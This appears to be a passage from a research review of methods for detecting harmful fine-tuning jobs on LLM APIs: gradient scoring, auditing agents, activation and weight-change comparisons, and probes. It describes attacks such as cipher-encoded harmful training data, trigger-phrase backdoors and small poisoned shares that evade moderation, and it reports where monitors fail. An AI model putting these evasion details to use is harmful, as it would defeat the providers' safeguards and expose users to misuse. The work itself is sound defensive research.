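Adding scores doesn't help when the effect of one example depends on another. In a toy model with two weights that start at zero, suppose the probability of an unsafe "Sure" depends on their product, z = w₁w₂. One group of training examples raises w₁ to 2, and another raises w₂ to 2. Either group alone leaves z at 0 and the probability at 0.5, but together they raise z to 4 and the probability to 0.98. The gradient of the loss on the unsafe answer is (0, 0) at the start, so every example and the file as a whole get a gradient score of zero. The one-step formula behind gradient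 similarity leaves out the term for this interaction, a · Hb, where a and b are the weight changes caused by the two groups and H is the Hessian.

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) found that defences that look for individually harmful examples, in training or in later use, are fundamentally limited in preventing misuse.

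The finished model reflects the combined effect of all the examples, however they interact. GradShield already tests that model before it scores any data.

### Testing the finished model

The simplest job-level check is to ask the finished model questions, but the result can depend heavily on how the provider runs the test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data varied from none to all. Kaplan then used 180 non-medical questions to test whether the model would turn down resources and access that its task didn't require. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers fell compared with a model trained only on correct medical advice.

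| Harmful share of the file | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

A training file that was three-quarters harmful seemed to have no effect when the model was tested with reasoning on, and the test was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 3 points unlikely. The same weights did 30 points worse with reasoning off. Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem either, because misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer was very rare. Part of the explanation may be that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Whatever the cause, a provider should test a reasoning model with reasoning on and off, especially if customers can turn it off.

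A model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances, such as after a certain phrase, is harder to detect. A fixed set of questions will usually miss these circumstances, but the customer's file may contain clues about them.

### An auditor that reads the file first

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigate fine-tuning jobs as a human auditor would. The auditor could read examples from the customer's file, get a summary of the whole file, run code, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to the style of the file. It ended each audit by giving the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

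This approach is useful because it examines the training file and the model together. In one job, the harmful conversations were written in a code that the model learned during training. The agent worked out the code from a few examples and used it to write a harmful request. The original model could not interpret the request, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. A safety test in plain English would have missed this behavior.

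Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. The harmful set included encoded data, insecure code, conversations about obedience, number sequences from a misaligned model, and an ordinary file in which 1% of the examples were bad. OpenAI's moderation service flagged nothing in most of these files. The harmless set included Alpaca, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

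The team ran more than 1,400 audits using different sets of tools. The table shows how often the agent flagged the harmful jobs it audited, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Customer's file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
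| File, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline result is the 56.2% detection rate in the last row, but it depends heavily on a single audit. It comes from 260 audits, 20 for each job, and only 100 were of harmless jobs, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. The row above seems a more reliable guide to what the agent could do, since its results barely depend on any single audit. In both rows, adapting the safety test to the customer's file made a large difference.

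Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues had already found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. A provider that wants to catch jobs that accidentally make a model less safe might welcome those flags. However, Egler and colleagues concede that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave, and a flag would then be better evidence of the auditor's strength than of a problem with the job.

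An audit with the file and questions took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so repeated audits are affordable. When the agent audited each job ten times and then ran a further audit using those ten reports, detection without any false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a current one would probably be better at working out what a strange file is for.

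### Comparing activations before and after training

An auditor still has to find a question that brings out the bad behaviour. Comparing the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning might make this unnecessary, if training changes them even on prompts that get a harmless answer. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes a version that needs no examples labelled as harmful:

1. Give the original model and the fine-tuned model the same 10 to 30 prompts.
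2. For each prompt, record both models' activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtract one from the other.
3. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, and remove the features that mostly reflect writing style.
4. Rebuild the difference from the remaining features and take its squared length. The average over all the prompts is the job's score.

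The alarm goes off when a job scores more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless jobs.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical data in which 1% to 20% of the examples gave harmful advice. The score separated these jobs from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.000), even at 1%. For comparison, Parekh also tested answers generated with a technique that exaggerates the differences between the two models, and found harmful ones only when at least 7.5% of the training examples were harmful.

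The gap between 1% and 7.5% may reflect the output test as much as the model. The test used 30 prompts, and at 7.5% it found four harmful answers. If a model gave harmful answers to 3% of prompts, a test of that size would find none about 40% of the time.

The control experiments matter more to a provider. Parekh replaced the harmful advice with the same amount of harmless text in a legal style, or with random tokens. CANARY's scores did not separate either kind of job from clean ones (AUC about 0.5). This suggests that the score responds to harmful content and not to every change in the data.

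That interpretation is hard to reconcile with how little the gap between the scores of contaminated and clean jobs grew with the share of harmful data. The gap was 3.3 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.7 with 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable amount assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the harmful share, which would make it about 66 standard deviations at 20%. The score therefore hardly measures how much harmful data a file contains, and some other feature of the contaminated runs may have contributed to the perfect separation.

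CANARY also had a lower AUC in other settings. It was about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B, where the scores of harmless jobs varied much more, and between 0.82 and 0.86 on the original small model with a LoRA of rank 4. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, rebuilt the method from its description and got an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.73 on LoRA fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in ways that matter, but this discouraging result comes from the test closest to what a provider would face.

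Kaplan's experiments also show that a large shift in activations doesn't necessarily mean worse behavior. Training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking, and the harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. Yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on the 180 questions. Kaplan could separate the two effects by comparing matched files, one correct and one harmful, but a provider has only the customer's file.

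In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues partly solve this by following seven traits at once, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved in the direction of each trait. A statistical model, fitted to 12 earlier runs of the same language model, then predicts how often the language model will give misaligned answers. Using several traits helps because the overall amount of movement can be a poor guide to misalignment. In two Llama runs, the model had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but it gave misaligned answers 4% of the time in one run and 29% in the other.

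They tested this monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on three new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (about four) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five). These are excellent results, though the checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from the same run tend to be similar. Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibration for a new type of model, a different training method or a longer run. That should be manageable for a provider that sells a few models with few settings to choose from.

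Activation differences can also show what a job taught. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "Culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model answer unrelated requests with recipes. They gave such clues to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

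A provider can usually learn the subject of a job by reading the file, so the method would be more useful for a file that a reader can't interpret. One of the 33 models had trained only on sequences of numbers that made it love cats, and the agent discovered this without asking the model anything. The traces were faint or absent after broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so a customer's file with varied content would probably leave fainter traces.

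### Comparing the change in the weights

Bao and colleagues designed a job-level relative of gradient similarity, which they call TRACE. The total change in the weights is the sum of every update in the run, so it includes any interactions between examples. They first fine-tune the original model on reference files of three kinds: compliance with harmful requests, refusals, and ordinary tasks. The average change from the first kind is μ_C, and μ_N is the midpoint of the averages from the other two. They then approximate the change from a customer's job as a mixture of the two:

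Δθ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Neither coefficient can be negative, and the score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If the best fit had γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the score would be 0.25. The calculation uses only the weights, so the provider does not have to run the customer's model or look at the data.

TRACE's average AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across four test settings. It reached 0.99 on pairs of jobs with identical requests, where the responses complied with the harmful requests in one file and refused them in the other. This is an advance because refusals had made the example-level methods in DATE-LM less accurate. In files of 10,000 varied examples, of which at most 10% were harmful, TRACE's scores on Llama and Qwen also rose steadily with the harmful share.

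TRACE did badly on harm that its reference files didn't represent. For models that gave toxic answers only after a trigger phrase, its AUC was 0.23, much worse than chance. Adding jobs of that kind to the references raised the AUC to 0.72. Like a gradient monitor, TRACE mainly finds the kinds of harm the provider has already thought of.

### Watching requests after release

A provider can also keep checking the model after customers start using it. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B on harmless data and on harmful conversations written in various codes. They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations at the last token.

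The probe classified over 99% of test requests correctly on average. For codes it had not seen in training, including one of an unfamiliar type, it classified between 96.8% and 99.5% correctly. It also classified at least 99.6% of harmless requests correctly. OpenAI's moderation service caught almost no encoded requests. A Claude model told to look for codes caught every request in some codes, but only 46% and 81% in two that resembled ordinary writing. The probe probably has an advantage because it reads the fine-tuned model's activations after the model has decoded the request.

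This kind of monitor does not judge the job before release. It checks one request at a time, so it could miss harm spread across many requests. Youstra and colleagues suggest that a provider could also use the probe's scores to reject datasets, but their results are only for requests.

### Which data caused the harm

Gradient scoring and the job-level methods require different things from a provider:

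| Method | Earliest use | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scoring | Before training | Harmful and safe reference examples |
| Auditing agent | After training | The original model and a capable auditor |
| CANARY | First checkpoint | The original model, 10 to 30 prompts and the scores of harmless jobs |
| Trait monitor | First checkpoint | The original model, 115 prompts and earlier runs with known results |
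| TRACE | After training | The original model and reference jobs for each kind of harm |
| Activation probe | When customers send requests | Activations from harmless and harmful fine-tuned models |

The provider already has the original model, which gives it an advantage over outside auditors. An outsider with no access to the weights could use *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which compares the two models' next-token probabilities, but the method requires a list of possible tasks that includes the tampered one.

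Job-level checks come later than gradient scores, so the provider may finish a whole training run before it learns that the job is bad. But the checks can take much less computing. Once the autoencoder exists, CANARY needs at most 60 forward passes for a job of any size, while gradient scoring of a file with 10,000 examples needs 10,000 forward passes and as many backward ones.

Defenders of gradients reply that a job-level test can show that a model is bad without showing which data made it so. An honest customer with a few damaging examples among thousands would want to remove them and try again. To find such examples, Reddy and colleagues collect the finished model's misaligned answers, compute their gradients, and look for training examples whose gradients point the same way. With models trained on insecure code, this method ranked the insecure examples above matched secure ones fairly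 reliably for one model, but only slightly better than chance for another. Jiao and colleagues had found that a fine-tuned model's own unsafe answers can be useless as references, so this kind of tracing may not work consistently.

The auditing agent can sometimes identify the data too. Its summary tool copies suspicious examples word for word, and in several audits the agent correctly explained how the file was meant to work. The agent is less likely to succeed with files like the number sequences, which it flagged least often of the eight harmful jobs.

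If the harm comes from a combination of examples, it may be impossible to attribute it to individual ones. In the toy model where z = w₁w₂, removing either group of examples would undo the harm completely, so a test that left out one group at a time would attribute all of the harm to each group. Gradient scores from the original model would attribute none of it to either group.

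## Do scores taken at the start predict the finished model?

GradShield and the method from He and colleagues both score examples on the original model, before the customer's job changes any weights. Each score estimates the effect of one small training step. A real job takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. An early score can therefore predict the finished model only if the effects of the steps roughly add up, or if the examples that look worst at the start stay worst throughout.

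The effects don't add up exactly, even in the toy model. The first step of job A should lower the loss on an unsafe "Sure" by 0.15. At that rate, 100 steps would lower it by 15, but the loss starts at 0.69 and cannot go below zero. Hu and colleagues' theorem allows for this with an error term that can be twice as large, relative to the estimated effect, in a job that is twice as long.

A provider that wants to remove the worst examples needs only the order of their scores, but that order can also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on facts about living things. It learned to tell animals from plants first, and birds from mammals later. Training on the dog made the network better on the sparrow in the first stage and worse in the second, and retraining without the dog confirmed the reversal.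 Such reversals may be rarer in fine-tuning, because the model already knows most of these distinctions, whereas this network learned everything from scratch.

### Drifting in a harmful direction

The most direct test for safety is in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked models through whole fine-tuning runs. They first looked for a harmful direction, a direction in weight space along which a model becomes less safe. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe conversations and subtracted the original weights from the result. Doing this with two collections, Aegis and BeaverTails, gave them two harmful directions. For a safe direction, they trained another copy to prefer the safer of two answers and again subtracted the original weights.

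Adding larger and larger multiples of a harmful direction to the original weights made all three models steadily less safe. Doing the same with the safe direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct steadily safer. Llama-2-7B-Chat was already very safe, and it responded predictably only to small multiples of the safe direction.

To follow a job, they measured how far the weights had moved along each direction:

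pₜ = (θₜ − θ₀) · d

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θₜ is the weights after t steps, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. In the toy model, if the harmful direction is (1, 0), the projection after three steps is 0.70 for job A and −0.70 for job B.

In the clearest run, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly for ten epochs. The projection on both harmful directions rose throughout, while the projection on the safe direction stayed near zero. They measured safety with a reward model that scores safer answers higher. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 as the projection on the harmful directions rose from 0 to 6. It then collapsed to below 1 as the projection rose more slowly.

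These units are hard to interpret, but elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3-8B models with safety scores of 3.7, 1.4 and −0.6 had attack success rates of 3%, 10% and 29%, respectively. A score just below 1 therefore probably means that the model complied with between 10% and 30% of harmful requests. That is less dramatic than "collapse" suggests, but most providers would still find it unacceptable.

Llama-2-7B-Chat also had a slow phase followed by a fast one on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the same two phases on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca.

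The two phases make it difficult to set an alarm. A provider that extrapolated from the first phase would expect little further harm, and one that waited for a clear drop in safety would have little time to act. The projection rises earlier, so it seems a better basis for an alarm, and a threshold of 6 would have stopped the Dolly job before the collapse. But when Qwen3-8B trained on 3,000 Alpaca examples, it finished with a projection of about 8 and a safety score of 3.8, so the same alarm would have stopped a job that stayed fairly safe. With 50,000 Alpaca examples, the projection reached about 12 and the safety score fell to −0.3.

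Early scores also have this problem. They estimate how far an example will push the weights in a harmful direction, but the damage from a push depends on how far the weights have already moved.

### What else lies in that direction

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues doubt that any direction in the weights is specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), they identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or unsafe conversations, and about the same share of each change lay along those directions. Keeping only this part of the change preserved more mathematical skill, and also more harmfulness, than keeping an equally large random part.

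Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay along the safety directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. The researchers conclude that models are sensitive to training of any kind along these directions.

A direction can reduce safety without being specific to it, so this does not refute the drift results, but it does suggest another explanation for why harmless jobs drift as they do. A harmful direction contains everything the model learned from 3,000 unsafe conversations, including their style, and ordinary datasets may teach some of the same things. The safe direction came from a different kind of training, so it may have less in common with a typical job. Wang and colleagues did not include a direction from harmless fine-tuning for comparison. One reason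 to prefer Bao and colleagues' design is that the reference jobs for TRACE include ordinary tasks.

Fine-tuning by itself does not seem to cause much of this damage. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, using either the datasets' answers or answers the model had written. Training on the model's own answers did far less harm. So whatever harmless datasets share with harmful ones is probably something in the content or format of the answers that is new to the model.

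### Five groups, five models

Wang and colleagues turned the drift into a score for individual examples, which they call sample-level quantification of safety degradation (SQSD). They compute the change that one training step on the example would make to each weight matrix and scale that change to length 1. The score is

Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

where uₘ is the scaled change to matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the harmful and safe directions for that matrix. He and colleagues also subtract a safe comparison from a harmful one, but their references are gradients at a single point. SQSD uses the result of a complete harmful training run, so it takes some account of how harmful training develops over many steps.

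The paper justifies the score with the same kind of approximation as the one-step formula. The dot product with the harmful direction should be roughly proportional to how much better the harmful model predicts the example than the original model does. If this approximation were accurate over the long distance between the two models' weights, a provider could compare their losses on each example using only forward passes, without computing gradients. The paper does not test this.

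The paper tests whether the ranking predicts damage. Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in a dataset, took 1,000 from each of five levels of the ranking, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the ASR for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. The last column gives the difference in percentage points between the top and bottom groups, averaged over all six combinations of three models and two datasets.

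| Method | Highest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 55 |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | 45.3% | 28.4% | 15.5% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 44 |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% | 44 |
| LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 34 |
| He and colleagues, gradients | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% | 7 |
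| He and colleagues, representations | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% | 1 |

SQSD put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 tests, counting each harmful direction separately. A random ranking would do so once in 120 tries. This is strong evidence that an example's gradient carries some information about the damage that example will do over a full run.

On Qwen3-8B, the examples that He and colleagues' gradient method rated most dangerous did the least damage. The method ordered the groups correctly in only one of the six tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, where the attack success rate fell from 56.6% for the group rated most dangerous to 16.9% for the group rated least dangerous. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens of each response and the newer paper's description of the method does not mention that restriction.

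Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), which compares activations, separated the extremes on Qwen3-8B and Dolly better than SQSD did (a gap of 83 points, compared with 69). But it ranked the third and fourth groups in the wrong order, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat it did not separate the extremes at all. *DataShield* (2026) also ranks examples by their activations, using a direction that represents compliance. Its 1,000 highest-scoring examples did more damage than those chosen by competing methods, and models trained on its 1,000 lowest-scoring examples became safer than they were before training. A provider that only wants to remove the worst examples or keep the best ones might therefore do well enough without gradients.

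The reward model, an even simpler alternative, rates an example's safety from its text. On average, it separated the extremes about as well as SQSD with the Aegis direction. SQSD has a clearer advantage in ordering the groups in between, which matters if a provider wants to judge a whole file and not just its worst examples.

The differences between neighbouring groups may be unreliable because each result comes from one training run. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on Dolly five times, with the same settings but different random seeds. After four epochs, one model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Random variation could hardly explain a fall from 71.3% to 2.6%, but it could easily reverse the order of 10.2% and 7.3%.

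The choice of test questions can matter more than the seed. When Wang and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples for Qwen3-8B, training on the middle group gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.7% on their main test but 76.0% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The top group's ASR on AdvBench was lower, at 70.0%. A provider relying on the score would have considered the middle group moderately safe.

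### Normalisation and starting weights

SQSD works only if each example's change is scaled to length 1. Without this step, the five groups from Dolly had ASRs of 13.1%, 31.6%, 41.3%, 16.9% and 0.6%, and responses in the top group averaged only 12 tokens. Wang and colleagues trace this bias toward short responses to two tokens that are hard to predict. The first token is hard to predict because a response could begin in many ways, and the marker that ends the text is hard to predict in a short response because the model gives a high probability to the response continuing. These two high losses raise the average more in a short response because it has fewer low-loss tokens to offset them.

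Subtracting the safe direction helped less than one might expect from He and colleagues' results. With the harmful direction alone, the gap between the top and bottom groups was still 65 points, although the groups were no longer in perfect order.

A bigger complication is which weights the provider uses to compute the gradients. SQSD looks for points in weight space where a small movement in the relevant direction changes safety a lot. For the harmful direction on Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 5,850 of about 6,250 in an earlier practice run on Dolly, by which time the model had drifted far from its original weights. When they used less sensitive points, the ASR of the top group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. The original model may well be one of these less sensitive points, since the early drift had little effect on its safety.

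The most successful score in the comparison is available before the customer's job starts, but the provider computes it on a checkpoint from a practice run rather than on the model the job starts from. This may not be a practical obstacle, because the practice run on Dolly also worked for ranking Alpaca. That suggests a provider could do one practice run for each model it sells and reuse the checkpoint for every customer.

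The result from the late checkpoint seems to conflict with GradShield, whose filter stopped working when Hu and colleagues scored examples on damaged models. The results may differ because the damaged models had already trained on harmful examples and had little left to learn from them, while the practice run used ordinary data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) argues more generally that influence scores from different checkpoints are not comparable, because each score describes a small change to a different model.

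A more serious concern is how Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoints. They usually took the most sensitive one, but in at least three of the 12 tests they took a lower-ranked one because the first choice did not predict the damage consistently. The result of 10 out of 12 is therefore partly due to choosing settings that worked, whereas a provider would have to choose before knowing the outcome.

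The scores transfer well between models, which is some reassurance. Scores from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put the five Alpaca groups in the right order for Qwen3-8B, with ASRs from 42.6% down to 1.6%. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ordered the groups correctly for the much larger Qwen3-32B, with ASRs from 28.9% down to 2.0%. A ranking that survives a change of model probably depends on broad features of the examples and not on the exact weights.

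However, a provider cannot work out from a correct ranking how much damage to expect. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the top-scoring group from Dolly at a fifth of the usual learning rate, the attack success rate was 13.9% instead of 71.3%. The decision to release a model depends on the size of the damage, and therefore on settings such as the learning rate, which an example's score does not reflect.

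### Effects that do not add

Suppose a customer's file contains ten copies of job A's example, and the toy model takes one step on each. The loss on the unsafe "Sure" falls from 0.69 to 0.23, a total of 0.46. Two ways of dividing this total among the copies give very different answers:

| Method | Effect of each copy | Sum over ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| One-step score on the original model | 0.15 | 1.50 |
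| Remove one copy and retrain | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Remove all ten copies and retrain | – | 0.46 |

The one-step score is too high because later copies teach the model less than the first one did. Removing one copy gives a figure that is too low, as expected from Garima and colleagues' point about copies. If the file also contained a different example whose removal changed the loss by 0.02, that example would seem worse than any single copy, although the copies together did far more harm. The one-step score would not rank that example above the copies.

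Retraining without one example is thus a poor standard for judging early scores, even though it is the usual subject of theorems about influence. The result of such retraining also depends heavily on chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), one example's effect on a small network was visible only after averaging over a very large number of training runs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this noise and the neglect of group effects among the theoretical reasons to doubt influence functions.

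There is still good evidence that the effects of individual examples can nearly add up if the method follows the whole run. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) worked backwards through every training step to calculate how the final loss would respond to each example's weight in the training data. They then removed random sets containing 1% of the examples and retrained Gemma-2B on the rest. The sums of their estimates correlated at 0.97 with the actual losses, while older methods did no better than guessing. This suggests that early scores go wrong mainly because they measure effects at a single point in training, and less because the effects don't add up.

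Random sets of 1% of the data will rarely include most of a cluster of similar examples, so the test gives little information about redundancy. The result also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data when the random choices are held fixed. It covers predictions of loss, not of whether a model will refuse.

Compute may not be a major obstacle if a provider needs only an average over many predictions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method needs a separate backward pass through training for every prediction, and that each pass takes about as much compute as training itself. But it also shows that one pass can handle a weighted combination of predictions, so a provider that cared only about the average safety score over its harmful test requests would need a single pass. Because the pass can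 begin only when the job has finished, it could help explain a failed safety test but could not give an early warning.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can have little effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. This limits any method that audits examples in isolation.

### An experiment that could settle it

A good test would compare predictions made before training with the finished models. The provider would collect a few hundred files like those its customers upload, score every example, and combine the scores into one prediction for each file. Before training anything, it would write down the predictions and the threshold for an alarm. It would then run every job to completion several times with different random seeds and measure what happened to each model.

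Testing whole files matters because the five-group test differs from real jobs in two ways. Each group contained examples with similar scores, while a customer's file mixes high and low ones. The groups also came from the same dataset, so the test cannot show whether a score means the same thing in a file of recipes as in a file of legal advice. If the meaning varies, a provider could not use one threshold for all its customers.

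The provider should also choose its safety tests beforehand, and use more than one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes a Llama model that, after training on school mathematics, seemed clearly safer than the original on one set of harmful requests but less safe on another. Someone who chose the test afterwards could therefore make almost any score look good or bad. The tests should also cover emergent misalignment, which none of the SQSD results measure.

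Simple predictors, which could include the average length of the responses, the share that begin as lists and the reward model's rating, would provide a baseline for the gradients. If they predicted the outcomes as well as the gradients did, the gradients would not be worth computing.

For the jobs that turned out badly, the provider could also check whether the high-scoring examples were responsible by retraining without them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on grammar. They used influence functions to choose 60,000 training sentences for each of 15 grammatical patterns, then retrained small language models without either those sentences or a random group of similar length and word frequency. Removing the chosen sentences harmed the models' grammar more in every case, by a median of 12 percentage points. The study required 270 retrained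 models. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not necessarily predict the size of an effect and may miss groups of redundant sentences. The scores also came from models that had already been trained, so the study is better evidence for the retraining test than for scoring examples early.

The jobs that Egler and colleagues audited cost an average of $120 each, so running 300 jobs with three seeds each would cost about $108,000, a modest amount for a large provider. A provider might be able to run a first version for much less by using past jobs, if its agreements with customers allow that. It would already have the files and safety test results, and would only need to compute the scores and commit to a threshold before looking at those results.

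## Can gradients reveal harm that the text does not show, in large datasets?

The case for using gradients depends mostly on detecting harmful data that looks innocent. Most of the evidence so far comes from files of a few thousand examples. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues applied gradient similarity to almost a million examples. They tested whether gradients can connect insecure code with the broad misalignment it causes, and whether removing the examples with the most suspicious gradients makes a trained model harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests).

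### Storing a gradient as 64 numbers

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, is a simplified version of the one that Li, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LoRIF*. It processes each example in three steps:

1. Run a language model forward over the whole text, then run the backward pass through only its last four transformer blocks. Blocks are the repeated units that make up a language model.
2. In each layer of those blocks, every token contributes to the gradient the product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiply each vector by a fixed random matrix that shortens it to 32 numbers. Adding up the products over all tokens then gives a 32-by-32 matrix.
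3. Find the two vectors of 32 numbers, u and v, whose product uvᵀ comes closest to that matrix, and store only u and v.

For a square layer with 4,096 rows, the full gradient has about 16.8 million numbers. The random projection from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) reduces this to 1,024. Storing u and v reduces it to 64.

The similarity between a training example and a harmful reference is

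s = Σₗ (uₗ · u′ₗ)(vₗ · v′ₗ)

where u and v belong to the example, u′ and v′ belong to the reference, and the sum runs over the layers l. For each layer, this equals the dot product of the two matrices that the vectors stand for. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). If u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1), the rows are (2, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up gives 8, and the formula gives 2 × 4 = 8 without building either matrix.

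Reddy and colleagues had tens of thousands of harmful references for their filter, so they clustered them and compared each training example with the average of its nearest cluster. They also divided by the norms, as LESS does.

The compression loses a lot of information. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, Li, Le and colleagues found that one pair of vectors kept 31% to 39% of the squared length of the projected gradient. SimpleLoRIF also drops their correction for curvature, on the grounds that a filter needs only a ranking and not calibrated estimates, but curvature can change the ranking too. Li, Le and colleagues retrained GPT-2 Small on 100 random halves of its data and tried to predict the results by adding up scores. Predictions from plain dot products had a rank correlation of 0.06 with the actual results, compared with 0.31 for a similar method that included curvature.

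However, curvature may matter less for finding harmful data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) filtered data that causes emergent misalignment and found that gradient cosine worked almost as well as EK-FAC, which does estimate curvature.

The choice of four blocks also came from a test unrelated to safety. Reddy and colleagues measured how well the gradients predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly learn to solve. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight raised it little further. The last four blocks might not be the best for detecting a loss of safety.

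Using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the team processed 939,343 examples in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 chips. One chip could therefore score a customer's file of 1,000 examples in about half a minute. Larger models take longer. Li, Le and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one newer chip to process 2.2 million examples with a 7-billion-parameter model, or about two minutes per 1,000 examples. The computing required is thus little reason not to score an ordinary customer's file.

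### Insecure code, before and after training

Betley and colleagues' experiment on emergent misalignment provides 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Reddy and colleagues took two models already trained on the insecure examples, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the answers that another language model classified as clearly misaligned. They then scored each coding example by its average gradient similarity to those answers.

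The table shows how well the scores ranked insecure examples above secure ones, measured by AUC. For the middle column, the team repeated the calculation on the original models, before any training on insecure code.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

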